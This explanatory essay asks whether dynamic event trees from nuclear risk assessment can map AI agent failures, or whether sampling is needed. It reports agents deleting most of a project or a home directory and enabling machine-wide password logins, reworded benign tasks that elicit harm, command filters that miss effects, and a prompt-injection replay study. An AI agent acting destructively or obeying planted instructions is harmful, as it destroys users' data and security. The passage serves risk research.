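# Dynamic event trees and AI agents with open-ended actions: branching or sampling?

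## What is a dynamic event tree, and why is an AI agent hard to fit into one?

A dynamic event tree maps the ways an accident can unfold. Analysts build it by running a computer simulation and splitting the run wherever something uncertain could go more than one way. Nuclear engineers use the method for reactors, where the uncertain events include a valve sticking or a battery running flat early. The result is a list of accident sequences, each with a probability.

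An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a command to run on someone's computer, and reads the result before choosing again. Agents sometimes destroy files or leak passwords, so a list of accident sequences with probabilities would be useful for them too. Such a list is harder to make for an agent because it can type anything, whereas a valve can only open or stick.

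### Ordinary event trees

The ordinary event tree predates the dynamic one and needs no simulator. It starts from an initiating event, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Event tree* defines as a challenge to plant operation. The tree then branches on whether each system that could respond works or fails, until every path ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

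The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (2016), a training course on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), includes a small event tree. After something goes wrong at the plant, four systems matter: the reactor protection system, emergency coolant pumps A and B, and the equipment that removes heat after the accident. Each system has a column in the diagram, where the path goes up if the system works and down if it fails.

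Four systems with two outcomes each would give 16 paths, but the tree in the course has only six. If pump A works, it doesn't matter whether pump B would have, so there is no branch for pump B. If both pumps fail, the plant is damaged whatever the heat removal equipment does. If the protection system fails, the path continues in a separate tree. Engineers can prune the tree this way because they know which outcomes make other outcomes irrelevant.

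To get the probability of a path, the analyst multiplies along it:

P(path) = P(e₁) × P(e₂ | e₁) × P(e₃ | e₁, e₂) × …

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the events on the path, and the vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is a conditional probability, the chance of an event given everything that has already happened on the path. The conditions can change the product a good deal. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that pumps A and B each fail once in 1,000 demands. If they were independent, both would fail together once in a million demands. But if they share a power supply, pump B might fail one time in ten when pump A has already failed, and then both would fail together once in 10,000 demands. In reactor work the first factor is usually a frequency, such as one initiating event per hundred years, so the product is also a frequency. No two paths can happen at once, so the analyst can add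 up the frequencies of all the paths that end in damage.

The course also lists limitations of PRA, including one that will matter for agents. Risk assessments typically leave out "errors of commission", where a person does something wrong rather than failing to do something right. An event tree with a column for a pump can include an operator forgetting to start it, but it has no column for an operator shutting a valve that no procedure mentions. Deleting the wrong folder is also an error of commission.

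### Letting a simulator grow the tree

Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* describes two weaknesses of ordinary event trees: the analyst fixes the order of events beforehand, and the tree does not explicitly capture the effects of timing.

Timing can change how an accident ends. LaChance, Cardoni and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Model Development and Application*, studied a blackout scenario at the Surry nuclear plant in which the grid connection and all the emergency diesel generators fail. A steam-driven pump can still feed water to the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, and the operators can adjust the pump's valve until the batteries run out. The valve then stays where they last left it. If it is too far open, the pump overfills the steam generators and shuts itself off, and if it is too far closed,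 the steam generators boil dry. The outcome and its timing depend on how long the batteries lasted, how fast coolant was leaking and what the operators did an hour earlier. A simulator can compute these interactions, which would be hard to draw as a row of columns in a fixed order.

In a dynamic event tree, the simulator's output determines where the branch points go. A branch point is a moment in a run when the analyst's software starts following two or more continuations separately. For example, when the simulated pressure passes the level at which a relief valve should open, the run splits into one continuation where the valve opens and another where it doesn't. If the pressure never gets that high, that branch point doesn't occur.

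*Simulation Based Probabilistic Risk Assessment (SIMPRA)* (Nejad, Parhizkar and Mosleh, 2021) describes how the software works through the branches. At a branch point, it saves the state of the simulated system and the list of branches. It runs the first branch to an end state, then returns to the most recent branch point, reloads the saved state and runs the next branch. It repeats this until no branches remain, except those removed by a probability cutoff. According to Parhizkar (2022), in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dynamic event trees are the most common dynamic method because they fit directly into the risk models that engineers already have.

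How big does such a tree get? LaChance and colleagues planned 648 sequences for their blackout. The steam-driven pump was either available or not, and the core degraded in one of three ways, which makes six combinations. Within each of the six, the software was to branch on five more things:

- the rate at which coolant leaks past the pump seals (three values)
- battery life (three values: 3.7, 5.45 or 6.55 hours)
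- how fast the operators cool the reactor down (two values)
- when a portable generator starts (two values)
- how long the crew takes to get a portable diesel pump going (three values)

That is 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 108 sequences, and six times 108 is 648. Fragile software, not the number of paths, kept the team from completing the full set. The software ran the 108 sequences one after another, and an error in the reactor simulator stopped every sequence still waiting in the queue.

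The operators are the part of a reactor that most resembles an AI agent. LaChance and colleagues used a model of the control room crew that branches on whether an operator relies on a remembered reading or checks the panel again, follows the written procedure or acts from general knowledge, accidentally skips a step or doesn't, and takes more or less time over an action. That is a short list for something as complicated as a person, but it is arguably defensible because operators work with a fixed set of controls and written procedures. An agent at a command line is far less constrained.

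### What an agent does at each step

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collect 290 public reports of agents misusing files and describe how an agent session works. The user types a request. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction such as "read this file" or "run this command". A program around the model, called the harness, carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then produces another call. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the task is finished. A trajectory is one complete run, including every action and result.

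On paper this looks like a perfectly good tree. Every step is a branch point, and the probability of a trajectory is a product of conditional probabilities, just as before:

P(trajectory) = the product, over all steps t, of P(actionₜ | history) × P(resultₜ | history, actionₜ)

The first factor comes from the model and the second from the computer it works on. An event tree for agents is mathematically possible, but the "history" and the number of possible actions make it difficult.

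To restart a reactor simulation, the software needs the present state of the plant and the crew (pressures, temperatures, valve positions, what the operators currently believe). Restarting an agent requires its history as well as the present state of the disk, because the model chooses its next action based on the text it is given, which includes the original request, the earlier commands and their output. Two runs with identical disks can still continue differently if, in one of them, the agent has read a note saying that the folder "old_stuff" holds the only backups.

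Text that has been dropped also matters. When a session gets long, the harness compacts the earlier part to save room, and instructions can be lost. Zhong and colleagues found this loss in 28 of their reports. A user's warning at step 1 might keep the agent out of a folder for 150 steps and then, after a compaction, have no effect at step 151.

All this can be saved and reloaded, since text is easy to store. But reactor tools can also keep a tree small by merging scenarios that have become similar. Merging is much harder to justify for an AI agent, because two runs that otherwise look the same might differ by a single sentence the agent read long ago.

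### An agent that clears a disk

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up 20 gigabytes on a laptop. The disk holds files nobody needs, such as old installers and temporary files, but also the only copy of the family photographs and of a week's work. The agent fails if it deletes anything the user would have wanted to keep.

This isn't far-fetched. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, a user switched off a delete protection so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. In another, an agent tried to remove a file whose name was a single tilde. The command line reads a bare tilde as the user's home directory, so that is what the agent deleted. Deletion made up 39% of the harmful operations in the incidents and demonstrated attacks they examined. (These are cases that somebody chose to report, so the figure does not give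 the odds that a given agent will delete something it shouldn't.)

What could the agent do at a single step, early in the task? Here are some of the options:

- measure which folders take up the most space
- empty the trash
- clear the cache of downloaded software packages
- delete every file over a gigabyte that nobody has opened for a year
- delete files that look like duplicates
- compress old logs
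- copy the photographs to cloud storage and delete the originals
- write a script that does several of these at once, and run it
- ask the user what to keep

Most of the nine branches are whole families of actions. The size limit could be 500 megabytes instead of a gigabyte, the age limit could be something other than a year, and the command could apply to different folders. Each choice gives a different command, and only some of those commands affect the photographs. The script is even harder to enumerate, because it can contain anything.

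An agent can also carry out the same action with many different commands. Zhong and colleagues list several ways to delete a file (`rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove`) and then refer to "countless alternatives". Conversely, one command can have very different effects depending on its arguments and on what is on the disk. For example, a line that runs a script called `cleanup.py` doesn't show which files the script will delete.

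Command filters give some evidence of how well listing commands in advance works. Many harnesses come with filters that match a command against patterns and then allow it, block it or ask the user. OpenAI's Codex has 120 such rules in 4,700 lines of code, and Anthropic's Claude Code has about 150. In 52 of the 290 reports, part of the cause was a filter that checked the text of a command and missed its effect. Filtering is also easier than building an event tree, because a filter only has to separate dangerous commands from safe ones, while a tree would have to include every command the agent might issue, with a probability for each.

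A complete list of the commands an agent could write would be hopelessly long. Language models write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 possible strings of 20 tokens. This is a rough upper limit that greatly exaggerates the problem, because nearly all of those strings are gibberish that no model would produce. The number of commands a model would plausibly choose from has to be determined empirically.

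Even the initiating event is hard to define. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, built a system that takes a harmless computer task, changes the wording slightly while keeping it harmless, runs an agent on it and adjusts the wording again based on what the agent did. For tasks involving the operating system, this process elicited harmful behaviour from Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of the reworded tasks it started from. In one case, the task was to set up an account with limited privileges, and the agent switched on password logins for the whole machine. Because the system searched for wordings that led to harm, the percentage doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. But the result does suggest that "free up some space" and "tidy my disk" may have to count as different initiating events, each with its own tree.

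Jones and colleagues also count a series of steps as harmful if each looks fine alone but together they do damage. In the disk example, an agent moves the photographs into a temporary folder, and forty steps later it empties all the temporary folders. Neither step looks like a failure by itself, so an analyst who labels branches one at a time, the way one labels a pump as working or failed, could miss the loss.

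### How fast the paths multiply

If a run has n branch points with b options at each, the tree has bⁿ paths. This number is manageable for small trees. *ETMA* (2020), a paper on event tree software, analyzes a protective circuit in a power system with six components that each either operate or fail, so the complete tree has 2⁶ = 64 paths. Ten two-way branch points give 1,024 paths, close to the size of the Surry blackout tree.

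If the agent has five options at each step, fewer than the nine listed above, there are 9,765,625 possible paths after ten steps and 5⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10^34, after 50. A computer finishing a million complete runs every second would need about 3 × 10^21 years to go through all the 50-step paths, roughly 200 billion times the age of the universe. A session may run to hundreds of steps.

Reactor analysts face a milder version of this problem. Parhizkar warns that the number of uncertain parameters in complex systems grows so quickly that exploring them with good confidence is generally infeasible, even on today's computers.

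The huge number of paths doesn't by itself settle whether to branch or sample. If a few hundred of the 9 × 10^34 paths accounted for nearly all the probability and nearly all the danger, an analyst could enumerate those and ignore the rest, as reactor studies do. Or the analyst could group actions by their effect on the disk, so that every command that destroys an irreplaceable file counts as one branch, however the agent phrases it. The remaining option is to sample, which means running the agent on the task many times and counting how often the photographs survive.

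## How do reactor studies keep their trees small?

Analysts start limiting the size of a dynamic event tree before the simulator runs, by deciding what may branch. Parhizkar and Mosleh (2021), in *Guided Probabilistic Simulation of Complex Systems Toward Rare and Extreme Events*, list the usual candidates: a change in hardware state, a change in a physical variable, a human action, or a software failure. The analyst picks a few of these and gives each a few possible outcomes. In the Surry blackout study, for example, battery life could have been any number of hours, but the team allowed only three values. A fourth value would have increased the planned tree from 648 sequences to 864. Adding a two-way branch point instead would have doubled it to 1,296.

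Using only a few values can hide an accident. If the plant were in danger only when the batteries lasted about four and a half hours, a tree with values of 3.7, 5.45 and 6.55 hours would show no danger at all. (MCDET, one of the methods that Parhizkar reviews, draws values at random and grows a separate tree for each draw.)

Analysts can also remove branches that don't affect the outcome, as with the backup pump in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's small tree. In the protective circuit that *ETMA* analyzes, this reduces the tree from 64 paths to 11, and their probabilities still add up to 1. Backups make the reduced tree larger. With a second current transformer (the part that detects a fault), it has 31 paths.

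### Following one branch at a time

The save-and-reload procedure of SIMPRA, a simulation-based risk method from the University of Maryland and the University of California, Los Angeles, is a form of depth-first exploration: the software follows one branch all the way to its end before trying the next. Suppose a simulated plant has lost its main cooling. After 10 minutes the pressure reaches the level at which a relief valve should open, and after 30 minutes a backup pump should start. (The times are invented.) The search then goes like this:

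1. Run the simulator to minute 10. Save the state of the plant and list the branches: the valve opens, or it stays shut.
2. Follow "valve opens" to minute 30. Save the state again and list the new branches: the pump starts, or it doesn't.
3. Follow "pump starts" until the run reaches an end state, such as stable cooling. Record the sequence and its probability.
4. Go back to minute 30, reload the saved state and follow "pump doesn't start" to its end.
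5. Minute 30 now has no branches left, so go back to minute 10, reload that state and follow "valve stays shut".

Saving and reloading avoids a lot of repeated work. If every path through a tree has ten two-way branch points, evenly spaced in time, the tree has 1,024 paths. Running each path separately from the first branch point would take 10,240 stretches of simulation, ten for each path. With saved states, the simulator runs each stretch only once, for a total of 2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024 = 2,046. The software also needs little storage, because it never has to keep more than ten saved states at once, one for each branch point on the current path.

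That is a fivefold saving, but the tree still has 1,024 ends, and an eleventh branch point would double that number. To make the tree smaller, the software has to leave some branches unexplored.

### The probability cutoff

In SIMPRA, the user sets a probability limit, Plim. The software multiplies the probabilities along each branch and stops simulating the branch when the product falls below the limit. It then adds the branch's probability to a running total called the truncated mass. Nejad and colleagues want this total kept low because a large one could introduce a significant error into the results. Parhizkar writes that SCAIS, another reactor platform, also eliminates branches because of their low probability.

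An invented example shows how well a cutoff can work. Suppose a system has ten components, each of which fails with probability 0.01, independently of the others, and the cutoff is 10⁻⁶. A path on which k components fail has the probability

P(path) = 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ

The 1,024 paths then divide up as follows:

| Failures on the path | Number of paths | Probability of each path | Total probability |
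|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.904 | 0.904382 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.00914 | 0.091352 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.0000923 | 0.004152 |
| 3 | 120 | 0.00000093 | 0.000112 |
| 4 or more | 848 | below 0.00000001 | 0.000002 |

A path with three failures has a probability just below the cutoff, so the software keeps only the paths with zero, one or two failures. These 56 paths hold 99.989% of the probability. The truncated mass is 0.000114, or about one in 8,800. The software never has to simulate the other 968 paths in full, because it drops the 121 branches that would have grown into them, usually as soon as a third component fails.

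Whether keeping 99.989% of the probability is enough depends on how many failures it takes to damage the system. If it takes two, the surviving paths give a damage probability of 0.004152, while the true figure is 0.004266. An error of less than 3% would rarely matter. If it takes three, none of the 56 surviving paths ends in damage, and an analyst who looked only at those paths would conclude that the system is never damaged, because every accident is in the 0.011% that the cutoff removed. This is a problem for safety work, since engineers add backups precisely so that no one or two failures can cause a disaster.

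The running total gives some protection against this mistake. In the worst case, every dropped branch would have ended in damage, so the true probability has to lie within a range:

P(damage on surviving paths) ≤ P(damage) ≤ P(damage on surviving paths) + truncated mass

The range is 0.00415 to 0.00427 if damage takes two failures, and 0 to 0.000114 if it takes three. In the second case, the analyst still learns that the risk is no higher than about one in 8,800.

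*STAMINA* (Neupane, Myers and colleagues, 2019) applies the same idea outside the nuclear field. The software analyzes random processes with a huge or infinite number of possible states. It stops exploring where the estimated probability falls below a threshold, sends everything beyond that point to a single "absorbing" state, and adds that state's probability to the upper bound on the result. One test case was a genetic toggle switch, a gene circuit that can be on or off. With a threshold of 10⁻³, the probability that the switch turns on when given the right chemical signal was somewhere between 0 and 0.9997.

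So a threshold of one in a thousand discarded nearly all of the probability. Each discarded state was unlikely, but there were so many that together they held most of the probability. The ten-component system avoids this problem because the single path without failures has 90% of the probability. A range this wide is useless, but it shows the analyst that something has gone wrong. In *STAMINA*, the software divides the threshold by 1,000 and tries again until the gap is smaller than 0.001 or it has made ten attempts. When the team asked how often the switch turns on by mistake, the first range was 0 to 0.70, and a threshold of 10⁻⁹ narrowed it to between 0.0131 and 0.0136.

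A range like this is reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate it are accurate. DYLAM (dynamic logical methodology) is an older method that generates the possible paths from an initial event. Parhizkar reports two criticisms of it: its cutoffs lead it to underestimate the probability of failure, and it ignores dependencies between component failures. The two faults can make each other worse. In the ten-component example, suppose two failures overload a third component, raising its probability of failure to 0.1. The three failures together have a probability of about 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁵, well above the cutoff. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate about 10⁻⁶ and drop the branch. The running total would also be too small, and the true risk could be above the calculated upper limit.

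### Steering the simulator toward trouble

A cutoff discards unlikely branches, even if the analyst is looking for them. SIMPRA therefore has a second way of exploring, which uses engineering knowledge to guide the simulator toward particular accidents. One program, the planner, proposes scenarios, and another, the scheduler, selects what to simulate next.

The planner works from a simplified model that the user builds. Nejad and colleagues illustrate it with an Earth observation satellite. The user lists the satellite's components, which of them back each other up, and the functions that depend on them. For example, sending data to the ground requires the transmitter, antenna, computer, software, power and data bus, and the thrusters that control the satellite's position. The user also draws a diagram of how the satellite moves between modes such as collecting data, standby, safe mode and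 failure. The planner uses this model to work out which sequences of component failures could lead to a bad state. It treats every component as either working or failed.

These scenarios are only outlines. The planner might produce "the computer fails during data collection", and the detailed simulator then calculates when that happens and what follows. Some outlines turn out to be impossible, and the simulation sometimes reveals problems that the planner didn't predict, so the planner uses the results to suggest corrections to the simplified model.

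At each branch point, the scheduler weighs the probability of each branch, the importance of the events on it and the expected entropy gain. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of end state i. A branch that ends safely 99% of the time and badly 1% of the time has an entropy of about 0.08 bits, while a branch with even odds has an entropy of 1 bit. The expected entropy gain is roughly how much the analyst can expect to learn from simulating a branch, so there is little point in rerunning one that always ends the same way. The scheduler is also meant to spread its runs across the important scenarios, so that it doesn't concentrate on one and neglect the rest.

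A guided simulator produces failures more often than they would really happen, so the share of runs that fail overstates the risk. The analyst has to weight each run to correct for this.

SIMPRA began as a NASA project, and its developers used it to look for things that could go wrong while the Space Shuttle climbed to orbit. Parhizkar and Mosleh report that it reached the states of interest much faster than a simulation without the planner. In the satellite example, the trouble came from an interaction between software and hardware while the satellite was sending data. Nejad and colleagues compared two remedies, an alarm on the ground that alerts a person and an automatic check on board, and the alarm did better in their simulations. Neither paper gives figures for these results, so it is hard to tell how much guidance speeds up the search. Parhizkar and Mosleh also say the entropy technique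 is still in early development.

Nejad and colleagues argue that the planner's list doesn't need to be complete, because the scheduler still chooses partly at random and will eventually reach scenarios that nobody planned. They believe that a large number of guided runs would reach every sequence of interest. That may be true, but they don't say how many runs it would take, and the planner doesn't steer runs toward sequences that nobody thought of.

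Parhizkar and Mosleh suggest that software could learn which points to explore, using an approach borrowed from reinforcement learning. Each run receives a value when it ends, and the software passes that value back to every point the run went through. It then steers later runs toward the points that tended to come before a failure. Their paper describes the framework but doesn't test it.

### More computers and more parameters

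ADAPT, short for Analysis of Dynamic Accident Progression Trees, stores the growing tree in a database and runs its branches on many computers at once. Researchers have connected it to a simulator for sodium-cooled fast reactors. Parhizkar says the parallel computing reduces running time significantly, but it doesn't make the tree smaller. A thousand times as many computers would allow only about ten more two-way branch points in the same time.

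RAVEN, from Idaho National Laboratory, relies more on sampling. It varies the timing and order of events, the starting conditions and the parameters of the physical models, and estimates how often something bad happens. Its developers demonstrated it in 2013 on a blackout in a simplified reactor, and a 2019 study used it for a site with three reactor units. Parhizkar considers RAVEN very powerful for small problems but warns that large parameter spaces generally require too much computation.

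Parhizkar and Mosleh write that the space of possible trajectories is "nearly infinite" even for systems of relatively low complexity. Reactor analysts keep their trees small because they can usually name the twenty or so things that matter and ignore the rest, so they haven't solved the general problem of trees growing too large.

### Simulating the people in the control room

The things people might do are harder to reduce to a short list than the things a valve might do, and reactor researchers have worked on this problem for decades. Their best-known tool is ADS-IDAC, which joins an accident simulator (ADS) to a model of how a control-room crew takes in information, makes decisions and acts (IDAC). It is the closest thing in reactor work to an event tree for an AI agent.

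In Parhizkar's description of the system, one module simulates the plant, another supplies the control panel readings, and a third represents the crew. The crew has three types of operator (a decision maker, an action taker and a consultant), each with a set of influences on their behaviour. A scheduler grows the tree from the interactions between the plant and the crew. In 2019, researchers added a reasoning module that gives the simulated operators knowledge, a memory and rules for diagnosing an accident, so they can do more than follow a procedure.

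A simulated operator can misdiagnose a leak if the diagnosis rules allow it, but it can't take an action that the programmers left out. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) write in *NuHF-Claw* that IDAC fits well with dynamic risk software but can be inaccurate about how long small tasks take on a particular control panel. In a dynamic event tree, an error of a few minutes could put an operator's action on the wrong side of a branch point.

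In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate the crews in the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2, played real crew members, from the senior engineer or supervisor down to the operator at the controls. They talked in rounds, each representing about ten minutes of the Three Mile Island accident or two minutes of the Chernobyl one. At the start of each round, the software gave them the plant's current state.

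The team ran the whole conversation 30 times for Three Mile Island and 20 times for Chernobyl, rather than branching on what the agents said. A separate agent, running on the same model, then read each transcript and reduced it to five measures, such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how much dissent it suppressed.

In the Three Mile Island runs that met all of the historical criteria, the simulated crew took 134.8 minutes on average to reach the diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes in 1979. However, a moderator agent checked the crew after every round and gave them private instructions when they departed from the historical events. In pilot runs without the moderator, the crew tended to reach the diagnosis too early. The close match is therefore partly a result of the moderator steering the crew toward what happened in 1979.

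Scoring the transcripts was also difficult. Seven of the 30 Three Mile Island runs produced no usable scores, and only 10 of the remaining 23 met all the criteria, compared with 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. Every run that fell short failed on the same measure, the share of procedural decisions that were wrong, which ranged from 0 to 100% in both scenarios. Xiao and colleagues blame the scoring agent, since the other measures were much more stable.

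They suggest feeding the results into dynamic event trees. A tree would receive, for example, a range of diagnosis times with a probability for each. It could stay small because it would branch on the diagnosis time rather than on the thousands of ways the conversation could have gone. This is only a suggestion so far, and it depends on knowing beforehand which few numbers about the conversation affect the plant.

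### A finite list with known probabilities

All these techniques start from a list of what can happen next. *ETMA* gives the requirements for this list, drawing on earlier mathematical work on event trees. The list must be finite and include everything that could happen at the branch point. The outcomes must all be different, no two may happen together, and their probabilities must add up to 1.

A relay that either operates or fails meets these conditions, but the agent clearing a disk doesn't. On the list of nine things it might do, "write a script that does several of these at once" overlaps with most of the others, and nobody could claim that the list is complete. An analyst could make it formally complete by adding a tenth branch called "anything else", but the software has to simulate each branch it follows, and it can't simulate that one without an actual command to run.

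SIMPRA allows only the planner's outlines to be incomplete. The detailed simulator must still be able to produce every event that matters, and the scheduler can only choose among the branches the simulator provides. Engineers can build such a simulator for a satellite because they designed its parts.

Assigning probabilities to the branches is a separate problem. *ETMA* assumes that the current transformer fails 0.06 times a year, which gives a failure probability of 1 − e^(−0.06 × 0.5), or about 3%, over six months. Engineers can estimate a rate like that from the records of many similar parts. There are no such records for how often a particular agent, asked to free up 20 gigabytes on a particular laptop, deletes the photographs. But a language model computes a probability for every token it could write next, and an analyst with access to those numbers can measure how many continuations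 are plausible at each step.

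## How many branches does an agent's behaviour have?

The number of branches depends on what counts as a difference. An agent clearing a disk might write "I'll start with the trash" or "Let me begin with the trash" and then run the same command. It might empty the trash before or after it clears the package cache, and the disk ends up the same either way. It might also delete photographs, which would change the outcome. An analyst could count possible token strings, distinct actions, or differences that change the outcome. An event tree needs branches only for the last of these, though token strings are the easiest to count.

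### Counting strings of tokens

At each point in an output, a handful of tokens usually hold nearly all of the probability. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the size of that handful with the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the whole output, this time with natural logarithms, and N is the length of the output in tokens. If a model chose every token by rolling a fair six-sided die, B would be 6. The effective size of the tree is then

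B^N = exp(H)

which is the number of equally likely outputs that would be as uncertain as the model's real, uneven distribution.

There are too many possible outputs to compute the entropy exactly, so Yang and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled outputs per prompt. They computed the entropy at each token for short outputs and averaged −log P over the generated tokens for long ones, where this average is close to the average entropy.

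The study compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that had also had alignment tuning. This further training makes a model follow instructions and behave as its developer wants. It cut the branching factor by a factor of 2 to 5 overall. At the start of an output, the drop was sometimes larger, from about 12 to 1.2.

Most of these measurements come from older models, Meta's Llama-2 (2023) and Llama-3 (2024). The branching factor also fell in two other families, OLMo-2 and Qwen3-4B, though less sharply in OLMo-2. Llama models with extra training in long reasoning had lower branching factors than ordinary chat models at every length that Yang and colleagues compared. Newer reasoning models may therefore branch less per token, but they also write many more tokens.

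A branching factor of 1.2 sounds like almost no choice at all. It is what you would get if roughly one token in four were a coin toss between two options and the model had no choice about the rest. But 1,000 tokens would then contain about 263 coin tosses, and

1.2^1000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^79

That is close to the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe. The true number of strings is probably higher still. Fifty samples miss rare continuations, so Yang and colleagues treat their values as lower bounds. They also let the models choose only among the most likely tokens that together held 90% of the probability.

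The branching factor usually falls as a model writes, because each new token narrows what can plausibly come next, but an agent also receives input from its environment, and surprising input raises the branching factor again. Yang and colleagues gave models a task, a partial plan and one message from the environment. In one scenario, a warehouse robot is carrying a fragile package down a corridor. The models' next steps branched more when the message was that a cart blocked the corridor than when everything was going to plan, although the effect was small for the most heavily tuned models. *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that, in agents that use tools, entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and that search results raise it more than the output of a Python program does.

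The pattern isn't universal. *AlphaDiana* (2026) compared the same model, Gemma-4-31B, under different harnesses. With one harness, entropy peaked at the first tool call and then fell, while with another it kept rising until about the fourth call in runs that ended in a wrong answer. A branching factor measured on chat replies is therefore weak evidence of how the same model branches when it works as an agent.

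An average also doesn't show where the branching happens. In a two-token output, a model that makes a two-way choice at each token has a branching factor of 2, and so does a model that makes a four-way choice at the first token and none at the second. Researchers locate individual branch points by computing the entropy Hₜ at each position t. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses exp(Hₜ) as the number of plausible continuations at one point in a model's reasoning.

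### Counting actions

Most of the 10^79 strings lead to the same few actions, because most of the coin tosses only affect the wording. As an invented example, suppose 260 of the 263 tosses choose between synonyms and the other three affect which command the agent runs. The strings then produce at most 2³ = 8 different commands. The branching factor doesn't distinguish the two kinds of toss, because it counts two synonyms as two branches.

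Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, counted the different sequences of actions that agents took when they repeated a task. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, for 8,000 runs in all. Each question required facts from several articles, and the agents had three tools: search for articles, open one, and give an answer. On average, ten runs of the same question produced 2.3 different sequences for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B.

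An analyst could easily draw a tree with two to four paths. But ten runs can't reveal more than ten sequences, and they will usually miss one that occurs once in a thousand runs. A command line also offers far more options than three tools. In all four models, questions that took more steps produced more distinct sequences. When Mehta gave the same models coding tasks with an unrestricted command line, average run length ranged from 10.5 steps (GPT-5) to 81.8 (Gemini 3 Pro). Mehta compares only the lengths of those runs, so the number of distinct sequences is unknown.

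Training also affects the number of branches. In a simulated household task from *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent had to find a spray bottle and put it in a cabinet. In seven of eight runs, it took the same six actions, and in the eighth it only looked in a different place. An agent trained to vary its approach found three routes in eight runs. A tree drawn for one version of an agent might therefore not fit the next version.

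Some distinct sequences of actions still end the same way. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) gives the example of an agent that books a hotel and then a flight, compared with one that books the flight first. The two runs disagree at both steps and finish with the same confirmed trip. (A tree could merge them, given a rule for which sequences count as equivalent.)

In Mehta's data, early disagreement between runs was a poor predictor of whether the agent would get the answer right. Given one question that a model mostly answered correctly and one that it mostly got wrong, picking the one on which its runs agreed more at the second step would identify the mostly correct one between 49% and 60% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for a random pick. An agent can also fail on its usual path, with hardly any branching. On 61% of the questions that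 Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly got wrong, its ten runs followed only one or two sequences.

### Differences that change the outcome

Two runs of the same agent usually diverge almost immediately. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 trajectories from three models working on 500 coding tasks. For one agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model always choose its most likely token, only delayed the split to token 56, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests still cause small differences.

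In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole folder and solved the task.

One pair of runs can't show that token 94 decided the outcome. Perhaps half of all runs that begin with "Let me search" also succeed. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), which trains coding agents by splitting their runs at selected steps, likewise warns that a single pair of random continuations, as in its own examples, doesn't establish what an action caused. Finding out requires rerunning the agent many times from the same point.

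Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CARL*, measured how much a single action affects the final score of an agent that answers questions by searching the web. At each of 294 decision points from 70 tasks, they had the agent choose its next action several times. After each choice, the agent finished the task with the randomness switched off, so any variation in the final score had to come from that one action.

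At more than half of the decision points, the choice of action made almost no difference to the score. At about 10% of them, or about 29 of 294, the standard deviation of the score was above 0.4. If answers are scored only as right or wrong, at least one choice in five at these points led to a different result from the rest. There were fewer than one of these points for every two tasks, so for this agent, at least, a tree that branched only there would be small. But the tasks were short, with about four decision points each, and the worst outcome was a wrong answer.

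### Replaying an agent up to a planted instruction

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent will read, such as an email telling it to send money to a different account. Reading the injection looks like a natural branch point, since the agent then either obeys or doesn't. In *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the outcome is already settled at that moment.

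They used AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, team chat, office and travel tasks. For each attacked run, they replayed the recorded tool calls up to the step where the agent first reads the injection, and checked that the resulting text matched the original byte for byte. This is easy in a simulation but harder on a live computer, because someone would have to copy the machine. From that point they ran the agent to the end of the task, eight times without reasoning and four times with it. They analyzed 18,091 such branches from several models.

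Let p(s) be the probability that the agent obeys the injection from starting state s, and ȳ the overall share of runs in which it obeys. The total variance of the outcome is ȳ(1 − ȳ), and it splits into variance between starting states and variance within them:

ȳ(1 − ȳ) = Var[p(s)] + E[p(s)(1 − p(s))]

Jia and colleagues report the share that lies between states:

V = Var[p(s)] / (ȳ(1 − ȳ))

If the agent always obeys from some states and never from the others, V is 1, and nothing that happens after the reading affects whether it obeys. If it obeys equally often from every state, V is 0. Suppose instead that the agent obeys 90% of the time from half of the states and 10% of the time from the other half. Then ȳ is 0.5, the total variance is 0.25, the variance between states is 0.16, and V is 0.64.

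| Model | Tasks | V without reasoning | V with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | all four sets | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-14B | banking | 0.81 | 0.64 |
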